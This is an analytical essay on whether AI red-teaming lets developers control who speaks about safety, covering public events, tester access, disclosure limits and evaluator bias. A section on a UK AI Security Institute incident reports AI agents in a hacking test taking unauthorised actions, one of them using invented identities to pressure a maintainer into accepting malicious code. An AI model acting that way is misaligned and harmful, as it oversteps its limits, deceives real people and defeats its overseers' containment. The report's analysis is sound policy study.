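If the health-advice chatbot ran on an open-weight model, the pharmacist could download that model and repeat her slow conversations as often as she liked. She might learn how often the model recommends a dangerous dose on its own. But her copy would lack the company's hidden instructions and the filter that checks whole conversations. She would have to go back to the chatbot to find out whether customers would see the dangerous answer, and the company could close her account.

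## The argument that red-teaming works as gatekeeping

The pharmacist can show that the health-advice chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but the company can answer that its red team made 400 attacks and its engineers fixed what the team found. She can't check this because she hasn't seen the tests. Journalists or regulators may well give the company's account more weight than hers.

The gatekeeping argument is a generalisation from situations like this one. In this argument, developers control the testing and then offer it as a reason to trust them, so red-teaming does more to determine who may speak about safety than to open AI systems to scrutiny. The full argument is a reconstruction from critics who hold different parts of it, and some of them might not accept the conclusion.

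### The premises and who holds them

The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer decides what the exercise covers.
2. The developer picks the testers.
3. The developer decides what the testers may publish.
4. The developer then cites the exercise as a reason to trust its product.
5. Red-teaming therefore governs who may speak with authority about safety more than it exposes the system to scrutiny.

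CSET supports the claims about scope and testers, and adds that a company's predictions about harm also affect what it does with the results. Weedon, a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, raised the same issue about OpenAI's 2025 contest when she asked who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention. A paper OpenAI released at the same time focused on biology, cybersecurity and "determined attackers". Weedon agreed that stopping them matters, but she didn't want hypothetical disasters to keep drawing attention away from harm that was already happening.

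The scope can also narrow without anyone ordering it. Ren and colleagues found that late testing creates unwritten limits on what testers can challenge, because by then a flaw in the basic design is so costly to fix.

The claim that developers pick the testers is true of most pre-release testing. It is much weaker after release, when anyone with an account can try to break a chatbot and anyone can download an open-weight model.

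*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, quotes a practitioner it calls Emily as saying that "companies get to decide what they report". Developers may not need a veto over publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors who hope to test a developer's next model may avoid findings that could lead the developer to deny them access. This pressure is plausible but hard to observe, because outsiders can't tell when an assessor has softened a report's wording.

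Plenty of evidence shows that developers cite their red-teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* lists five models whose system cards describe it. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) reports that companies were promoting red-teaming as central to AI safety, and that it was the first accountability measure in the agreement seven AI companies made with the White House that year. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* objects that developers advertise their models' safety based on internal red-teaming that neither the government nor independent researchers can validate.

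Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, try to explain why people accept such claims. They start from a problem in software testing. The number of paths through even a simple program grows exponentially, so testers can't run them all and have to predict the program's reliability from a sample. Red-teamers have the same problem with language models. They can find gaps in a model's safety training, and engineers can retrain it on the prompts that exposed them, but no number of rounds can guarantee that the next prompt is safe.

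Officials and the public still want a guarantee of safety. Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies instead offer visible risk-management routines and announcements that acknowledge the remaining problems and promise research to solve them. They take this idea from studies of how governments manage fears about terrorism and migration. In their view, these practices made safety claims acceptable even though the tools could not support them, and prepared the way for Executive Order 14110 to treat safety training and red-teaming as sufficient.

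That last step overstates what the Order did, because the Order also asked for standards and reports to the government. Spelda and Stritecky base their account on company announcements, policy documents and earlier research, and did not measure whether red-teaming made officials or the public trust a company more. It is therefore well documented that companies cite their tests, but much less clear how many people this persuades.

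### Public events after the system exists

Public events look like a counterexample to the claim that developers use red-teaming to keep control. At DEF CON in 2023, thousands of people with no ties to the AI companies attacked the companies' models, and judges accepted about half of their submissions. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* examines whether such events give the public any real influence. Data & Society, a research institute, produced it with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that had helped with the DEF CON event. The researchers interviewed 26 people and observed three public events.

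Singh and colleagues found a "power asymmetry" in the timing of public red-teaming. Organisers invite the public to evaluate systems that companies have already built, so participants can report that a chatbot gives bad medical advice but have no say in whether to build it. The researchers compare public red-teaming with the button for reporting a post on social media, because both turn people's concerns into labelled data that a company can use for training.

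Developers could reply that a model is never really finished and that public input improves the next one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this reply but still consider such input a very narrow form of participation. Some of their interviewees doubted that anyone used their findings. A contractor called David had heard that the developers might use his team's prompts to update their safety filters, and possibly revise their content policy, but he never learned whether they did either. Zuri, a community college student who took part at DEF CON, valued the chance to change who had power over AI, but worried that companies looked good for listening to communities while they were "just harvesting data".

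The events also taught students how the models fail, and some planned to study them further. One organiser argued that the public just wants protection and doesn't want to be involved in the details of designing AI. If that is right, involving the public late is a problem only when it fails to protect people.

The scope at DEF CON was fixed too, though not by the companies alone. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues point out that the organisers set all 21 challenges in advance and grouped them under principles from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This left no room for unexpected kinds of failure, and some participants thought the exercise shouldn't count as red-teaming. The fixed challenges did make success easy to judge. In more than 1,000 submissions, for example, a contestant got a model to reveal the hidden credit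 card number. Friedler and colleagues also praise the event for an openness that cybersecurity red-teaming has traditionally lacked.

Weedon, similarly divided, welcomed OpenAI's contest but asked whether such testing really examines risk or mainly performs "externally imposed accountability rituals". She left the question open, so her comments support the gatekeeping argument only as a suspicion, which OpenAI could answer by showing what it did with the findings.

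### Separate gates for models, testers and findings

Critics sometimes seem to want stricter and looser control at the same time. Their demands make more sense once the gates are separated.

| Gate | What it controls | What many critics want |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether a developer may release a model or keep it on sale | A stronger gate, so that a bad result can stop a release |
| Testers | Who may test, and with how much access | A weaker gate, so that more people can test without the developer's approval |
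| Findings | What counts as a failure, and what testers may publish | A weaker gate, so that unwelcome results reach the public |

A practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues thought OpenAI should not start training GPT-5 until it had dealt with what red-teamers found in GPT-4. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that legislators require independent evaluation depending on risk. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding information. Both proposals would strengthen the gate on models.

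Longpre and colleagues want to weaken the other two gates. Their proposed safe harbour would protect good-faith research even when it exposes a company to criticism. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep full editorial control and that no payment depend on the result. These demands are compatible, just as a city can require restaurants to pass an inspection and still let any customer complain in public.

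In most cases, developers can release a model regardless of what their red team finds, and they decide who sees it beforehand and what those people may publish. Not every critic wants to reverse this. Security researchers who complain about refusals, for instance, want fewer restrictions on models as well.

A developer can also give everyone access to its models while restricting which findings count. In its 2025 contest, OpenAI let anyone download the two models and attack them, but a panel judged the entries and only new vulnerabilities were eligible. OpenAI had released the models under an open licence before the testing began, and Weedon noted that it therefore could not withdraw them later if they caused harm.

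Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that developers are not the only gatekeepers. They studied joint tests by ten government AI institutes. For a July 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and labelled material in Kiswahili. Its staff co-authored the results. But Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models, even for the tasks it had written.

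In all three of the network's published exercises, the leading institutes also ran the tests and built the tools for analysing them. Canada, like Kenya, had no documented role in running models, so national wealth can't fully explain which countries ran them. The records don't show whether either country wanted to run them. Still, the arrangement may have affected the results. Automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the judges' mistakes had little control over the judges.

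Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap". They also studied 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa, most of which were not red-teaming. They rated African researchers as partly independent at most when those researchers designed a study but depended on others for computing power or access to models. This result is partly true by definition, because the criteria for independence include being able to run and repeat a test. It still shows why admitting more testers may change little. People can write the attacks and get credit as authors while someone else decides how to score the answers and whether to run the test again.

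One project on sentiment in South African languages was largely independent, using a university's own hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. Its main limit was its reliance on volunteers. Independent work on publicly available models can be fairly cheap, but money alone doesn't give researchers access to unreleased ones.

### Reasons to keep some restrictions

The best defence of gatekeeping is that some findings, such as a working jailbreak, are dangerous to publish. Singh and colleagues add that if companies had to publish every failure, they might test less often or choose tests they expected to pass. They cite Micah Zenko's examples of organisations that took vulnerable machines offline just before a penetration test.

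This is a good reason to withhold the wording of an attack or to delay publication while engineers work on a fix, but a weaker reason to hide how often attacks succeeded or which risks nobody tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that developers may want to review a report before publication to protect sensitive information, but warns that strict review can delay disclosure and discourage evaluators from raising concerns.

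Developers can also argue that few people have the necessary skills. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to use independent outside evaluators, but only if they can find qualified ones, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Even specialists are struggling. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark because models now do so well on routine tests (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

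Scarce expertise justifies choosing testers carefully for a difficult biology or hacking test, but not excluding people from tests that need different knowledge, such as whether a chatbot understands Kiswahili or gives worse advice to older people. Restricting access may also prolong the shortage, since people learn to test advanced models partly by testing them.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect. *Position* (2025), a paper about evaluating proprietary systems, notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Anyone who obtained the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) would get much of that value without paying for it, so developers have good reason to control access to them. Evaluators have reason to keep their questions secret too, since handing them over in advance could ruin the test. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told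 Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it.

Both sides can publish how many attacks succeeded and whether the repair worked without revealing the weights or the questions. The case for secrecy is harder to judge when the evidence comes from a company's monitoring records or training methods, because the details that would convince a reader may also be useful to a competitor.

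### The UK institute's July 2026 incident

Testing can itself put people at risk, as when AI agents in a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute acted against real people and organisations. Staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

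In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the discovery and found no evidence of real-world harm.

This was not red-teaming in the narrow sense, but red-teamers use similar access. The institute accepted part of the blame. It had allowed internet access without the usual safeguards and had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so the agents believed they could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. These setup errors can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had what they needed to succeed within them.

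The incident strengthens the case for restricting who can test a capable agent without its safeguards. If a well-funded government institute could lose control of such a test, a volunteer with a laptop could too. But the institute was already on the developers' list of trusted testers, and its approval didn't prevent the incident. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. That conclusion supports rules about containment and monitoring, which a developer could apply equally to friendly and critical testers. The incident has little bearing on people like the pharmacist, whose chatbot can only write answers.

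The institute also published an embarrassing account of its own mistakes. It notified GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, before publishing the account, and it planned an outside review by METR. It could therefore protect the people affected without hiding what had happened.

### The charge against outside evaluators

In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 2026), the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online accuses outside evaluators of trying to become the gatekeepers themselves. It describes a cycle in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay for journalism about the danger, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. The group compares evaluators with the specialists who helped social media companies decide what users could post. It fears that unelected experts will determine which AI systems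 people may build and what those systems can output.

Much of the group's evidence concerns people's associations. One researcher who advised OpenAI on public participation had earlier proposed ways to restrict Donald Trump's posts on Facebook. The group also objects to the political views of METR's chief executive and to METR's work with RAND, which the group says gets more than half its funding from the US government. None of this shows that politics changed the result of an evaluation.

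The concern about bias is still reasonable. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recognises that evaluators can have financial, political or ideological conflicts of interest. Evaluators can disclose a financial conflict or withdraw from the work. Political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify, and the paper calls for research on how they affect judgments. An evaluator who believes that AI threatens humanity may interpret an ambiguous result differently from one who thinks the danger is exaggerated. Owning shares in the developer may also affect how an employee interprets such a result.

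For now, the charge overstates evaluators' power. METR and Apollo Research work inside companies at the companies' invitation, and neither can stop a release. The charge would be stronger if governments made such evaluations compulsory, as the group fears. Whoever approved the evaluators would then control who could test models, and the evaluators might gain some control over which models were released. The joint tests that Adan and colleagues studied already show how a few institutes can set the rules for others. A law could reduce the danger by letting several organisations with different funders and outlooks evaluate models, and by requiring them to publish their methods.

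Both accusations can be true, because developers could choose a small group of evaluators who could then become the only outsiders officials take seriously.

### Danger or embarrassment

Restricting a finding is not necessarily wrong, so restrictions alone don't show whether red-teaming works as gatekeeping in the critics' sense. A better test is whether the restrictions depend on how dangerous a finding is or how embarrassing it is.

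Many red-teaming findings are both dangerous and embarrassing to publish, so withholding them reveals little about a developer's motives. A new universal jailbreak, for example, helps attackers and makes the company look careless. Findings that are only dangerous or only embarrassing are more informative. If a company never tested its chatbot in Spanish, publishing that fact would embarrass it but give an attacker little help. Evidence that a model is very good at hacking can be alarming and also good publicity. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the UK institute's incident was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. A developer that advertises frightening abilities but hides ordinary failures is probably protecting its image more than the public.

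Some of the evidence is consistent with concern about danger, such as Anthropic's secrecy about its early national security tests. Developers have also allowed embarrassing findings to become public. OpenAI disclosed that the UK institute had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, and Anthropic did not use its veto when METR called its risk report inadequate. Apollo's terms with OpenAI forbid redactions made only to remove an unfavourable finding.

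Other restrictions apply whether or not the information is dangerous. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, anything an assessor discovers using an unreleased model is confidential, whether it is a route to a weapon or a mistake about history. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such rules protect trade secrets and are simple to enforce, so they don't prove that OpenAI wants to hide bad news, but they do allow it to.

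In a few cases, the wish to avoid embarrassment explains the restrictions better than safety does. The data from DEF CON's 2023 contest did not show which company had supplied each model. The organisers still described the strategies that succeeded, so withholding the names mainly spared the companies an unflattering comparison, although differences in the models' safety training would also have made that comparison unfair. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was looking for evidence of copied works, which could expose the company to lawsuits but would hardly endanger the public. In the study by Ren and colleagues, managers stopped the attacks on the weather-prediction system although its weakness had not been fixed.

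Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that companies' reports omitted details such as the cost of an exercise or the repairs that followed. Embarrassment may also explain some of these omissions, but so may indifference or the lack of any rule requiring the information.

Fear of embarrassment can also lead companies to test more. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that much of the investment in pre-release testing comes from the fear that people will find faults in the first week. This is a practical reason to weaken gatekeeping over findings, because a company that outsiders could never embarrass might test less. But a rule that made every internal test public could reduce the incentive to look for faults in private.

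The gatekeeping argument is strongest for unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and a company's internal systems. Outsiders can study these only with the developer's permission, so the developer largely controls who can speak about them from direct knowledge. Readers usually can't check what the developer says about them.

The gatekeeping argument does not fit all red-teaming. Cisco's researchers published attacks on eight open-weight models, and hobbyists have shared jailbreaks since ChatGPT's first weeks. The argument also wrongly attributes to red-teaming a power that comes from owning the model. If OpenAI ended its external red-teaming, outsiders would see less of its unreleased models, and nobody new would gain access. Red-teaming could add credibility by making a company's control look like openness, but there is little direct evidence of how much it does this.

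Nobody outside the companies can yet say how often they suppress a finding because it is embarrassing. There is no public count of the reports that developers rejected, the passages they removed or the testers they turned away. An independent reviewer with access to records of all three could check directly whether embarrassment was the reason.

Suppose the health-advice company reviews 50 findings from outside testers before publication. The reviewer sorts them by whether they contain details an attacker could use and whether they make the company look bad, then counts how many the company removed. The numbers are invented.

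| | Makes the company look bad | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contains details an attacker could use | 12 of 15 removed (80%) | 4 of 5 removed (80%) |
| Contains no such details | 9 of 18 removed (50%) | 1 of 12 removed (8%) |

The company removes findings that could help an attacker equally often whether or not they are embarrassing. Among the harmless findings, it removes half of the embarrassing ones and hardly any of the others, which suggests that it is protecting its reputation. The reviewer would still have to check whether the embarrassing findings contained more trade secrets. Transluce plans to publish which access requests OpenAI refuses, which would supply a small part of the missing record.
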